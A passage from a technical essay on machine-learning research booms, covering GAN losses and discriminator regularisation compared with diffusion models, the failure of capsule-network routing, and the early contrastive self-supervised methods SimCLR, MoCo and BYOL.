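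*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) reported an FID of 3.17 on CIFAR-10, the best at the time, but on larger images its samples were only about as good as those of ProgressiveGAN, an older model. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) reported better FIDs on ImageNet than BigGAN-deep, the leading GAN, with 2.97 for images 128 pixels wide and 4.59 for images 256 pixels wide. Its models also covered more of the variety in the data. Diffusion models were also easier to scale, and most image generation research moved to them.

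Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion models drew on quite a lot of GAN research. They suspected that GANs were ahead partly because researchers had refined GAN architectures so heavily, and they tried some of the same components. Using BigGAN's blocks to change the image size lowered FID by 1.2 points, the largest gain from any single change in that set of tests. GANs could also trade variety for better-looking images. Dhariwal and Nichol gave diffusion models the same ability by using a classifier to steer each denoising step towards the desired class. A single number controls how strongly the classifier steers.

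GANs kept a large advantage in speed. A GAN generates an image in one pass through the network, while Ho and colleagues' method used 1,000 denoising steps. Dhariwal and Nichol could match BigGAN-deep with 25 passes, but that was still 25 times as many.

### FID and its faults

FID outlasted the competition between GANs that made it popular, and researchers now use it to score diffusion models too. Its faults are now well known. Lucic and colleagues point out that a program that stored the training images and returned them would get an excellent score. FID also compares only means and covariances. For example, a feature of real images might always be either −1 or +1, equally often. A generator whose values for that feature follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 would match it perfectly by this measure, even though most of its images would be unlike any real one.

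The FID depends on how you compute it. When Lucic and colleagues compared one set of real CIFAR-10 photographs with another, using 10,000 images, the FID was 5.19, not 0. Ho and colleagues' lower score of 3.17 can't mean that their generated images were more realistic than photographs. The two teams computed the score under different conditions. Small differences in implementation can change the result, so Dhariwal and Nichol recalculated other models' scores with their own code wherever they could.

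Using a network trained on ImageNet in a GAN's discriminator causes a subtler problem. FID also relies on such a network, so the generator may learn to match the features that FID measures without producing better pictures. Huang and colleagues cite a finding by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues that this lowers FID without improving results in tests with human viewers. StyleGAN-XL, which has this kind of discriminator, has an FID of 1.85 on CIFAR-10, slightly better than the 1.96 of Huang and colleagues' model. But its recall, which estimates how much of the real data's variety a generator covers, is 0.47, compared with 0.57 for their model.

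### Why limiting the discriminator works

The most durable additions to the 2014 loss limit how sharply the discriminator can react to small changes in an image. A toy GAN shows why this helps. Suppose each image is a single number, every real image is 0, the generator always outputs *θ*, and the discriminator gives *x* the score *ψx*. With the Wasserstein loss, the discriminator is trained to lower *ψθ* and the generator to raise it. If both learn in very small steps, *ψ* changes at the rate −*θ* and *θ* changes at the rate *ψ*. *θ*² + *ψ*² therefore stays constant, and the pair circles the solution at (0, 0) forever.

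The R1 penalty, which Mescheder and colleagues studied in 2018, adds

(*γ*/2) E[‖∇*D*(*x*)‖²]

to the discriminator's loss, with the average taken over real images. In the toy GAN the discriminator's slope is *ψ*, so *ψ* now changes at the rate −*θ* − *γψ*. This makes *θ*² + *ψ*² fall at the rate 2*γψ*², and the pair spirals in to the solution. WGAN-GP's penalty doesn't do this, because it pushes the slope towards 1 even when the generator's output is already perfect, and the slope then moves the generator away again. Mescheder and colleagues proved that R1 makes ordinary GANs converge if training starts close enough to the solution. The difference between the two penalties is small on paper, but today's methods mostly use the one that goes to zero.

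Spectral normalisation, also from 2018, limits the discriminator by dividing each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. No layer can then stretch its input. WGAN's weight clipping had a similar purpose, but it limited each weight separately rather than the effect of the whole layer.

### How few of the old tricks a GAN needs

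By the time of StyleGAN2, good GANs relied on many extra techniques. One of them, minibatch standard deviation, gives the discriminator a measure of how varied a batch of images is, so that it can recognise mode collapse. To find out how many of these techniques were necessary, Huang and colleagues built R3GAN without ten of StyleGAN2's features, including minibatch standard deviation.

They replaced the non-saturating loss with the relativistic pairing loss, which Jolicoeur-Martineau had proposed in 2018. It scores a generated image only by comparison with a real one, using the difference *D*(*G*(*z*)) − *D*(*x*). The generator can no longer succeed just by moving its images across a single boundary between real and fake, because each image is scored against the real image it is paired with. They also used two gradient penalties, R1 on real images and the equivalent R2 on generated ones.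 The table shows a small network's results on StackedMNIST, where the divergence measures how unevenly the generator covers the 1,000 digit combinations.

| Loss and penalties | Combinations found | Divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic, R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.08 |
| Classic GAN, R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.93 |
| Relativistic, R1 only | training failed | – |
| Classic GAN, R1 only | training failed | – |

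R1, a gradient penalty on real images, wasn't enough to stabilize training here. It is proven to make training converge only near the solution, and training doesn't start there. It also does little to restrain the discriminator on early generated images, which look nothing like real ones. The choice of loss mattered too, but only after penalties on both real and generated images had made training stable.

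The relativistic loss did badly without a penalty when Jolicoeur-Martineau first tested it, so a comparison of losses alone under equal conditions could have led researchers to dismiss it. Huang and colleagues found its value by pairing it with a penalty from a different part of the literature. Retests that change one component at a time can miss such combinations.

R3GAN is much simpler than StyleGAN2 and did at least as well on faces, which matters more than the size of its lead. In the main comparison, its FID was 2.75 against StyleGAN2's 3.78, or 27% lower, but Huang and colleagues had tuned R3GAN's settings for that result. In the earlier step-by-step test, where R3GAN mostly inherited StyleGAN2's settings, its FID was only 6% lower, at 7.05 against 7.52.

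GANs may have fallen behind diffusion models partly because their designers kept using old architectures. On ImageNet pictures 64 pixels wide, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.09 in one pass, while EDM, a strong diffusion model, reached 2.23 in 79 passes. BigGAN-deep, an older GAN, had reached 4.06. But R3GAN's recall was still a little lower than that of many diffusion models, and Huang and colleagues hadn't tested it on larger ImageNet pictures or on generating images from text. Its clearest use so far may be where data are scarce, as in the work on embryo images in *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025).

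### Adversarial losses inside other systems

The adversarial loss is now more common as part of a larger system than as the whole method. Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion, run the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image and use an autoencoder to turn the result back into pixels. An autoencoder trained only to minimise pixel errors tends to produce blurry pictures, because averaging several plausible details keeps the error low. Developers therefore add a discriminator that penalises blur. HiFi-GAN, a widely used speech synthesis system from 2020, applies discriminators to the sound wave and trains them with the least-squares loss that did poorly on CIFAR-10 in Lucic and colleagues' test.

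Adversarial losses also help make diffusion models faster. Distillation trains a student model to do in one or a few steps what its teacher does in many. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists a family of distillation methods that use a discriminator, for both images and video. *Towards One-Step Causal Video Generation via Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a video method that uses the relativistic pairing loss to make a model's output after *n* steps resemble its output after *n* + 1.

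Zheng and Yang (2025), in *Revisiting Diffusion Models*, tested whether the adversarial loss alone could turn a diffusion model into a one-step generator. They took a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and continued training it with the non-saturating loss, without training it to match the original model's images. It reached an FID of 1.66 after 5 million training images, where a GAN trained from scratch might need 100 million. Freezing about 86% of the model's parameters improved the score to 1.54. They argue that the diffusion model had already learned most of what it needed, and that the adversarial loss only had to adapt it to use that knowledge in one step.

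The R1 penalty improved the FID from 1.98 to 1.66. Altering the discriminator's input images, a standard way to stop it memorising them, made the result worse. However, Zheng and Yang's best discriminator used networks trained on ImageNet, so some of these low scores may come from the problem Kynkäänniemi and colleagues described.

### The 2014 loss in 2026

Li, You and Huang (2026), in *ROAD*, a paper from October 2026, used the same approach on much larger models. They started from SDXL, a diffusion model that generates images from text, and turned it into a one-step generator with a single adversarial loss. That loss is the non-saturating one from 2014. The other main parts also have a clear origin in the GAN boom:

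- As in Projected GAN, from 2021, the discriminator doesn't see the image directly. It reads features from a frozen vision network after a random mixing step.
- Spectral normalisation limits every learned linear layer in the discriminator.
- A version of R1 keeps the discriminator's slope small on real images. This discriminator produces many scores per image, and the usual penalty applies only to their average, so large slopes in opposite directions can cancel out. Li and colleagues penalise the slope of each score separately.

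Li and colleagues found that the random mixing caused trouble in long training runs. Projected GAN used the same random mixing throughout training. When ROAD did this too, its image quality improved quickly and then got worse. They think the two networks had adapted to one particular view of the features. Choosing a new mixing every 5,000 steps largely solved the problem.

ROAD reached an FID of 11.03 on 10,000 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. In the ablations, training collapsed with an ordinary Transformer as the discriminator. Spectral normalisation and two other limits on the discriminator's sensitivity made training work, with an FID of 14.54. Refreshing the mixing lowered the FID to 12.08, and the new version of R1 lowered it to 11.03. The three limits were added together, so these figures don't show how much spectral normalisation contributed by itself.

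Li and colleagues measured the FID every 500 steps and reported the best checkpoint, so a run of 40,000 steps had 80 chances at a good score. This gives ROAD an advantage in comparisons with other teams' released models. It probably doesn't explain the gain from refreshing the mixing, because picking the best checkpoint helps unstable runs most, and the runs with a fixed mixing were less stable.

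The table compares ROAD with SDXL and with three other one-step versions of SDXL. HPSv2 and PickScore automatically estimate which images people would prefer, and higher scores are better.

| Model | FID | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, many steps | 19.29 | 28.33 | 22.11 |
| ROAD | 11.03 | 28.58 | 22.13 |
| SiDa | 15.23 | 27.80 | 21.72 |
| DMD2 | 19.01 | 28.36 | 22.09 |
| Hyper-SDXL | 33.66 | 29.97 | 22.71 |

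ROAD's FID is far better than its teacher's, but their preference scores hardly differ. Hyper-SDXL has the worst FID in the table and the best preference scores, although its developers trained it using a model of human preferences, which may inflate those scores. ROAD's FID of 11.03 is therefore good evidence that its images statistically resemble real photographs, but weak evidence that people would like them more. The reduction in training time may matter more in practice, since ROAD matched the best FID of one version of DMD2 with about a ninth of the computing time.

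### Which variants contributed

The parts of the variant literature that lasted are mostly methods for constraining the discriminator. ROAD and R3GAN don't use WGAN's loss, but WGAN's requirement that the discriminator's slope stay small led researchers to gradient penalties and spectral normalisation, which are still in use. WGAN was therefore useful even though its loss didn't replace the old one. R3GAN and some video models still use the relativistic loss, and speech models still use the least-squares loss. None of the later systems described here uses BEGAN's autoencoder discriminator or DRAGAN's version of the gradient penalty, and most of the variants listed in the GAN Zoo contributed nothing to these systems either.

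ROAD uses ideas from very few of the thousands of papers on generative adversarial networks. The adversarial loss dates from 2014, spectral normalisation and R1 from 2018, and the projected discriminator from 2021. This fits the argument that a boom is valuable for its rare successes, though, as with SwiGLU, a small group of researchers might have found these methods without a boom.

The boom's defenders have a better argument based on timing. R1, spectral normalisation, the relativistic loss, BigGAN and StyleGAN all appeared in 2018, after Lucic and colleagues first posted their study. Researchers who left GANs because of the study would have missed most of what lasted. If they had only stopped inventing new losses, they would have missed little besides the relativistic loss.

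## Why capsule networks did not scale

Capsule networks did well on small images of digits in 2017, but nobody has since made them competitive on large photographs. The evidence mostly suggests that the routing algorithm was flawed, though it applies more to the 2017 algorithm than to the general idea of capsules. A less well-supported explanation is that existing hardware and software ran the algorithm too slowly for researchers to give it a fair trial.

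### The objection to pooling

A convolutional network checks for the same small patterns at every position in an image. A step called max-pooling then divides the image into small regions and keeps only the strongest response in each. This makes the network less sensitive to small shifts, but it discards the exact positions of the patterns. The network may then detect two eyes, a nose and a mouth without detecting whether they are arranged as a face.

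*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* raises a second objection. Convolution handles shifted objects by using the same detectors everywhere, but it has no similar way to handle rotation or stretching. You could add a copy of each detector for every combination of changes, but four kinds of change with ten settings each would require 10,000 copies. The number of training images needed to cover every combination grows in the same way.

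Capsules use geometry to handle changes in viewpoint. If you know the position, size and angle of a nose, you can work out those of the face, and the calculation is the same matrix multiplication from any viewpoint. A network that had learned the matrix could in principle recognise faces at angles it had never seen.

### Routing by agreement

Sabour, Frosst and Hinton's algorithm connects a layer of lower capsules, which represent parts, to a layer of higher capsules, which represent wholes. For each image, it works as follows:

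1. Each lower capsule *i* predicts the output of each higher capsule *j*. This prediction, or vote, is *û*<sub>*ij*</sub> = *W*<sub>*ij*</sub>*u*<sub>*i*</sub>, where *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is the lower capsule's output and *W*<sub>*ij*</sub> is a learned matrix.
2. Each lower capsule divides its output among the higher ones. The share that goes to *j*, the coupling coefficient, is *c*<sub>*ij*</sub> = exp(*b*<sub>*ij*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*b*<sub>*ik*</sub>). Every *b*<sub>*ij*</sub> starts at zero, so the first shares are equal.
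3. Each higher capsule adds up its weighted votes to get *s*<sub>*j*</sub> = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *c*<sub>*ij*</sub>*û*<sub>*ij*</sub>. A squashing function keeps the direction of this vector but changes its length from ‖*s*<sub>*j*</sub>‖ to ‖*s*<sub>*j*</sub>‖² / (1 + ‖*s*<sub>*j*</sub>‖²), which is always below 1. The result is the capsule's output, *v*<sub>*j*</sub>.
4. The algorithm adds the scalar product *û*<sub>*ij*</sub> · *v*<sub>*j*</sub> to *b*<sub>*ij*</sub>. This product is large when the vote agrees with the output, so capsules that agree become more strongly connected.

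Steps 2 to 4 usually run three times. The strongest connections should then form a parse tree showing which parts belong to which whole in that image.

Suppose the lower capsules have found a triangle and a rectangle, which could belong to a house or a boat. Both capsules vote (2, 0) for the house. For the boat, the triangle capsule votes (0, 2) and the rectangle capsule votes (0, −2), because the two shapes imply boats facing opposite ways. In the first round, each capsule splits its output equally between the house and the boat. The house's total is (2, 0), which has a length of 2, and squashing reduces that length to 0.8. The boat's votes cancel, so its output is zero.

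The agreement with the house is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and the agreement with the boat is 0. In the next round, the house's share rises to e<sup>1.6</sup> / (e<sup>1.6</sup> + 1), or 0.83.

| Round | Share sent to the house | Length of total | Length of house output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 3.33 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 3.88 | 0.94 |

In this example, the house had already won in the first round, before any routing took place. Routing only increased its lead.

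### The results of 2017

A single round leaves every share equal, so it serves as a baseline without routing. The table compares it with three rounds and with an ordinary convolutional network. Both capsule networks were also trained to redraw the image from the output of the correct capsule.

| Test error (%) | Convolutional network | Capsules, one round | Capsules, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
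| MNIST digits | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Overlapping digits | 8.1 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

On MNIST, routing prevented four mistakes in 10,000 images. Without the redrawing task, it made almost no difference: the error was 0.34% after one round of routing and 0.35% after three. The results on overlapping digits are much better evidence for routing, because it reduced the error by 2.3 percentage points on a far larger test set.

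The result that attracted most attention came from AffNIST, a set of slightly rotated, stretched or shifted digits. Sabour and colleagues trained a capsule network and a convolutional network on digits that were only shifted. The capsule network scored 79% on AffNIST and the convolutional network 66%, although both scored about 99.2% on untransformed digits. This looked like the ability to handle new viewpoints that capsules were meant to provide, but the paper doesn't report an AffNIST result with only one round of routing.

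On CIFAR-10 photographs, seven capsule networks combined had an error of 10.6%, about the same as that of the first convolutional networks tested on that dataset. Sabour and colleagues suggested that capsules tend to account for everything in an image, which is difficult when backgrounds vary. They expected that researchers would need many more small insights before capsules could beat a mature technology.

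Other researchers then proposed many variants. *Capsule networks with non-iterative cluster routing* (2021) mentions new routing methods, capsules combined with GANs, and capsules used to outline objects in images and recognise actions in video.

### Routing compared with random connections

Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, tested five routing algorithms against simple baselines, the kind of test on which neural architecture search had done poorly. They kept each network the same but replaced its routing with equal connection strengths, or with strengths drawn at random between 0.8 and 1.2. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over three runs. "Best routed" is the best result from two, three, five or ten rounds of routing.

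| Algorithm | Equal | Random | Best routed | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapsNet (the 2017 version) | 90.86 | 91.09 | 88.93 | 86.49 |
| EMCaps | 93.03 | 93.17 | 92.76 | 92.35 |
| OptimCaps | 93.39 | 93.31 | 93.16 | 92.32 |
| GroupCaps | 91.36 | 91.27 | 91.51 | 90.29 |
| AttnCaps | 93.20 | 93.08 | 83.16 | 42.57 |

Choosing the best number of rounds favors routing, but only GroupCaps beat its baselines, and its 0.15-point lead is well within the noise. Routing didn't help with rotated or shifted digits either.

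Paik and colleagues also found that routing rarely changed the answer. On MNIST, they classified each digit twice, by the capsule with the largest value before routing and by the capsule with the strongest connections after it. Both methods were right on 95.75% of the images, and exactly one was right on 1.75%. As in the house example, routing mostly strengthened a decision the network had already reached. With more rounds, nearly every connection strength went to 0 or 1, because a stronger connection pulls the output towards its own vote, which strengthens it further. The network then cannot represent doubt about which whole a part belongs to.

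One limitation is that these networks passed each image through ResNet-34, a strong convolutional network, before the capsules, which may have left little for routing to do. But Paik and colleagues got no improvement when they used a two-layer network instead, or when they stacked two to five capsule layers. They concluded that researchers should look for a better routing algorithm rather than give up on capsules.

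### A better baseline for transformed digits

The 79% on AffNIST still needed an explanation. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations*, point out that a capsule adds up *c*<sub>*ij*</sub>*W*<sub>*ij*</sub>*u*<sub>*i*</sub>, so training could build the coupling *c*<sub>*ij*</sub> into the matrix *W*<sub>*ij*</sub> and make routing unnecessary. The replacement is exact only if the coupling is the same for every image, but routing is supposed to compute it separately for each one.

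Gu and Tresp also identified a flaw in the matrices. Each lower capsule sees one patch of the image and has its own matrix, which is trained only on strokes that appear in that patch. If a rotated digit puts an unfamiliar stroke there, the matrix may produce a meaningless vote. They therefore made all the lower capsules use the same matrices.

*Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) then examined the convolutional network from the original comparison, which lacked global average pooling, a common step that averages each detector's response over the whole image. Gu and colleagues built a simple network with that step and stopped training each model at about 99.2% accuracy on ordinary digits, as Sabour and colleagues had done.

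| Network | Parameters (millions) | AffNIST accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 2017 | 35.4 | 66 |
| Capsules, 2017 | 13.5 | 79 |
| Capsules, no routing | 13.5 | 81.81 |
| Capsules, shared matrices, routing | 7.5 | 89.03 |
| Capsules, shared matrices, no routing | 7.5 | 93.21 |
| Convolutional, average pooling | 5.3 | 94.11 |

Removing the routing improved results whether or not the matrices were shared. The best result came from a plain convolutional network with average pooling, which discards even more information about position than the max-pooling that the case for capsules had first objected to. Filter size also mattered. The 2017 capsule network used filters nine pixels wide, while the convolutional network it was compared with used filters five pixels wide. When Gu, Tresp and Hu gave both networks five-pixel filters, the capsule network's lead fell from 13 points to about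 4.

Routing did help with overlapping digits, as it had in 2017. In the ablation, accuracy was 93.26% with routing and 90.07% without it, and average pooling worked badly because it mixed the two digits. A different convolutional network, with large filters and no average pooling, scored 97.11%, compared with 95.18% for capsules. So an ordinary network beat capsules on each task, though no single one did so on every task, as Gu, Tresp and Hu acknowledge.

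Gu and Tresp worked on both of these studies, but *RobCaps* (Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues, 2023), by a separate group, also found that dynamic routing adds little robustness to such transformations.

### Capsules that stop learning

If routing built parse trees, a capsule would send its output to different places for different images. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues tested this in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023) with 121 architectures, 81 on AffNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10. They measured how much each capsule's connections varied between images and converted the result into an effective number of destinations.

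In a network with five capsule layers, capsules in the second and third layers had fewer than two effective destinations each. When one of these capsules was active, it sent its output to nearly the same place every time. Gu and Tresp's argument holds under this condition, so the matrices could have done the routing. All 16 capsules in the first layer were active for every image, so they weren't detecting parts that some images have and others lack. Capsule lengths also changed when the image was rotated or stretched, although they should have stayed the same.

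Many of the capsules were dead, meaning their output stayed near zero for every image. In the fourth layer, 63% were dead on average, leaving about six live capsules to distinguish ten digits.

Dead capsules can't recover because a vote is the product of a matrix and a capsule's output, so the gradient for each is proportional to the other. If both shrink to a hundredth of their usual size, both learn about a hundredth as fast, and at zero they stop learning. Capsules in the top layer avoid this because the training loss acts on them directly.

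Capsules died even when Mitterreiter and colleagues used a gentler squashing function, so the original function's strong shrinking does not fully explain the problem. The gentler function shrinks a vector of length 0.1 only to 0.095, compared with about 0.01 for the original. The table gives the accuracy of their best network at each depth.

| Routing layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
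| AffNIST (%) | 88 | 88 | 86 | 85 | 84 | 83 |
| CIFAR-10 (%) | 78 | 79 | 77 | 69 | 49 | 43 |

This is a serious problem for a method that needs several layers to build a hierarchy of parts and wholes.

Routing may not be the only cause, though, because deep stacks of capsules evidently have trouble training even without it. Mitterreiter and colleagues write that equal connections give better accuracy because they keep every capsule in use. Equal connections were more accurate on AffNIST, where they scored up to 92%, but on CIFAR-10 routing did as well or better in every comparison they list. One network with four routing layers scored 66% on CIFAR-10 with routing and 13% with equal connections, when guessing would score about 10%. They seem to have chosen these architectures for their accuracy with routing, but the advantage this gives routing is unlikely to explain a gap of 53 points.

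The best capsule result on ImageNet that Mitterreiter and colleagues could find was 60.07%, from a 2019 network with a different routing method. The ordinary network that SimCLR matched scored about 76%, so the capsule network was well behind a standard design. The leading networks scored about 90%, though that comparison is harsh because they came several years later.

### The explanation from slow tools

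Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, argue that a new idea might also fail because it doesn't fit existing software. Most research runs on accelerators such as graphics processors, whose software relies on a small set of large operations that engineers have tuned by hand. Anything that doesn't fit those operations runs slowly. This is one case of the wider argument that hardware helps determine which ideas succeed.

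According to a 2019 summary of their paper on a computer science blog, Barham and Isard found that convolutional capsules ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on accelerators. Tools that generate new operations automatically didn't help much. In one trial on a standard convolution, the generated code was still eight times too slow after an hour's search. The best workaround was to build capsules from existing operations, which meant copying and rearranging about 100 times as much data as necessary.

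Barham and Isard criticize the software, but they don't claim that capsules would have succeeded with better tools. A defender of capsules could still argue that researchers never gave the idea a fair trial. Developers of faster routing methods also thought that the amount of computation mattered. *Fast Dynamic Routing Based on Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* (2018) attributes the absence of capsules from large tasks such as ImageNet to the complexity of routing.

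Part of that problem comes from the design rather than the code. The 2017 network has 1,152 lower capsules with 8 numbers each and 10 higher capsules with 16 numbers each. Each pair of lower and higher capsules has its own matrix, so the network needs 1,152 × 10 × 8 × 16, or about 1.5 million, weights for these connections. Mitterreiter and colleagues calculate that the same design would need 44 billion weights for full-size ImageNet pictures with 1,000 classes. Sharing matrices or using fewer capsules would reduce that number, but better software would not.

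### Whether faster code would have helped

The two explanations predict different results on small images. If slow code was the main problem, capsules should do well on images small enough to train on despite the slow code, and fall behind only on larger ones. If the routing algorithm was the main problem, routing should often fail to help on small images too, and adding layers should make the results worse.

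The results fit the second prediction much better. Paik and colleagues trained every network for 50 passes through the data, and routing still did worse than random connections. The five-layer network with so many dead capsules had at most 16 capsules in a layer. Mitterreiter and colleagues also trained networks large enough to fill a processor's 48 gigabytes of memory, and the deeper ones did worse.

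Fixing the vanishing gradient requires changing the calculation itself. Faster code would only calculate the same gradients in less time, and the same capsules would still die. Some researchers tried to change the calculation with the tools they had. *Adaptive Routing Between Capsules* (2019) attributes the vanishing gradient in stacked layers to dynamic routing and proposes another algorithm. *DeepCaps* (2019) proposes a convolutional form of routing, because the original connects every capsule in one layer to every capsule in the next.

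Better tools could still have helped indirectly. If each experiment had taken a tenth of the time, researchers could have tried more algorithms and might have found one that worked. Slow code is a reasonable explanation for why researchers tried so few of the possible algorithms, but a poor one for why the 2017 algorithm failed on digits.

It is harder to say whether the general idea was wrong or only early. Mitterreiter and colleagues note that capsules have no formal definition, so it is often unclear whether a new network tests the idea, and a supporter can blame any failure on the implementation rather than the idea. There is good evidence that routing by agreement, as people built it, doesn't produce parse trees, but no comparable evidence about every possible way of representing parts and wholes.

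### What the boom left

Capsules have not become a standard tool, but two parts of the 2017 network, the squashing function and the redrawing of the image from the correct capsule, are useful without routing. Gu, Tresp and Hu found that both made an ordinary network's representations easier to interpret. Changing one number in the representation then altered a recognisable feature of the redrawn digit, such as its angle or stroke thickness.

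Mitterreiter and colleagues also explain what went wrong by comparing routing with attention, the mechanism in Transformers. Both use weights that add up to 1. In routing, each lower capsule divides its output among the higher ones, so a higher capsule can receive almost nothing, whereas in attention each output divides its weights among the inputs, so its total input weight is always 1. Mitterreiter and colleagues argue that this is why attention doesn't suffer from the same vanishing gradient.

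Attention also takes less computation. For *n* vectors of *d* numbers each, a routing layer takes time proportional to *n*²*d*², while attention takes time proportional to *n*²*d* + *nd*². With 1,000 vectors of 64 numbers, routing takes about 60 times as much computation. But nobody designed attention to build parse trees, as capsules were meant to, so it isn't a repaired version of capsules.

In 2021, Hinton proposed a different approach to parse trees, the GLOM architecture, which does not use routing. According to Mitterreiter and colleagues, nobody had implemented it by early 2023.

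Some work on the original algorithm continues. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) proves that the routing procedure converges. This adds to the theory but doesn't answer the earlier criticism from Paik and colleagues, who had seen no failure to converge. They objected that the connections settled at 0 or 1.

### How much the test cost

Researchers could test capsules on small images with modest equipment, which was not true of the first architecture searches. The first broad comparison with random connections came in July 2019, 21 months after the paper that started the boom. The early part of the boom was a reasonable way to find out whether routing by agreement worked.

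Sabour and colleagues already had a version of their network with one round of routing, so testing it on AffNIST would have taken little extra work. Average pooling was also common in image classifiers by then, so they could have tested a baseline that used it. Either test might have shown in 2017 that the most exciting result had little to do with routing.

The later part of the boom is harder to defend. Researchers kept publishing new routing methods until at least 2021, after Paik and colleagues had shown that five existing ones shared a weakness. Another variation on the same feedback loop was likely to fail for the same reason, so these papers amounted to fewer independent attempts than their number suggests. A paper that got a deep stack of capsules to train properly, even on CIFAR-10, would have been more useful than one reporting another small gain from a single layer.

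## How contrastive self-supervised learning converged on simple recipes

In self-supervised learning, several teams removed parts that other people thought essential and reported what happened, whereas capsule researchers kept the routing procedure and varied its details for years. The leading self-supervised methods turned out to have much in common. With careful tuning, an early one, SimCLR, nearly matched a rival published a year later. People still use several descendants of these methods in 2026, though the most accurate ones aren't the simplest.

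### Learning from two views of one image

These methods make two altered copies of a photograph, called views, by cropping it at random and changing its colours. They then train a network, the encoder, to give the two views similar representations. The representations therefore have to leave out what the alterations change, such as position and lighting, and keep what stays the same, which usually includes what the object is.

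The choice of alterations matters a great deal. If the program only crops, the encoder can match two crops of one photograph by colour alone, because they usually contain a similar mix of colours. Distorting the colours removes this shortcut. When Chen and colleagues, the SimCLR team, raised the strength of the distortion from one-eighth to full, accuracy rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, and adding blur brought it to 64.5%. In a network trained with labels, the same changes lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 75.4%, so copying the best settings from ordinary training would not have led to them.

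These accuracies come from linear probes, trained on the frozen encoder's outputs with the ImageNet labels. The usual encoder was ResNet-50, which has 24 million parameters. With it, SimCLR reached 69.3% after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training images), about 7 points below the same network trained on labels. SimCLR matched that network, at 76.5%, by using a ResNet-50 four times as wide, with 375 million parameters.

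### Why the output might collapse

If training only rewards similarity between views, the encoder can succeed by giving every image the same output. The views then match perfectly but the representation is useless, a failure researchers call collapse.

Contrastive methods prevent collapse by comparing each view with other images as well, which they call negatives. Most use a form of the InfoNCE loss from the 2018 paper on contrastive predictive coding:

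loss = −log [ exp(*s*<sup>+</sup>/*τ*) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*s*<sub>*k*</sub>/*τ*) ].

Here *s*<sup>+</sup> is the similarity between the two views of one image, and the sum runs over that match and all the negatives. The temperature *τ* sets how sharply the loss distinguishes similar from dissimilar images. This is the loss you would use to train a classifier to pick the right match from a list.

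Suppose one view of a dog has a similarity of 0.8 to the other view, 0.7 to a photograph of a wolf and 0.1 to a photograph of a teapot. With *τ* = 0.1, the three exponentials are about 2,981, 1,097 and 3. The right match gets 73% of the total, so the loss is 0.31. Training pushes each negative away in proportion to its share, which is 27% for the wolf and less than 0.1% for the teapot. With *τ* = 1, the shares are 42%, 38% and 21%, so much of the push goes into separating the dog from the teapot, which the encoder can already do.

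If the encoder collapsed, all three similarities would be 1 and the right match would get a third of the total. The loss would be log 3, or 1.10, which is much higher than 0.31. Adding more negatives would raise the collapsed encoder's loss further.

Changing the temperature changed SimCLR's linear-probe accuracy by several points. Accuracy was 64.4% with *τ* = 0.1, 59.7% with *τ* = 0.05 and 58.0% with *τ* = 1. Better performance on the training task also did not guarantee higher linear-probe accuracy. SimCLR normally scales all outputs to the same length before comparing them. Without that step, it picked the right match about 92% of the time instead of 88%, but linear-probe accuracy fell to 57%.

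### Queues, large batches and a part to throw away

InfoNCE works best with many negatives, and the first big methods differed mainly in where they got those negatives. MoCo, which Facebook researchers introduced in late 2019, uses a queue of outputs from earlier batches. The encoder changes while those outputs are in the queue, so they become out of date. MoCo therefore computes them with a momentum encoder, a copy whose weights slowly follow the main encoder's. Each training step typically moves the copy's weights 0.1% of the way towards the main encoder's.

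SimCLR dropped the queue and the copy and used the other images in the batch as negatives. A batch of 8,192 images provides 16,382 negatives for each pair, but Chen and colleagues needed up to 128 cores of Google's specialised processors to train with batches that large.

SimCLR's more useful contribution was probably its projection head, the small network between the representation and the loss. A nonlinear head raised accuracy by more than 10 points over no head and by 3 points over a linear one. The head is discarded after training because the representation before it gives accuracy more than 10 points higher than the head's output does. Chen and colleagues suspect that the loss removes information about whatever the alterations changed, and that most of this removal happens in the head. In their test, a small network identified how an image had been rotated 67.6% of the time from the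 representation, but only 25.6% of the time from the head's output, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Chen and colleagues write that nearly all of SimCLR's components had appeared in earlier work, and they credit its success to the combination. The first MoCo had scored 60.6% with a ResNet-50. The MoCo team soon adopted SimCLR's projection head and stronger image augmentation. The resulting method, MoCo v2, overtook SimCLR with batches of ordinary size, which showed that SimCLR's very large batches were optional.

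### Training without negatives

Later in 2020, a DeepMind team dropped the negatives. Their method, BYOL, trains one network to predict its momentum encoder's output for the other view, using a small extra network called the predictor. Nothing in the loss prevents collapse, but BYOL didn't collapse. The team thought the momentum encoder was important for avoiding this, since accuracy dropped to 0.3% when they removed it.

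Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, removed it successfully. Their method, SimSiam, sends both views through the same encoder and minimises

½*D*(*p*<sub>1</sub>, stop(*z*<sub>2</sub>)) + ½*D*(*p*<sub>2</sub>, stop(*z*<sub>1</sub>)),

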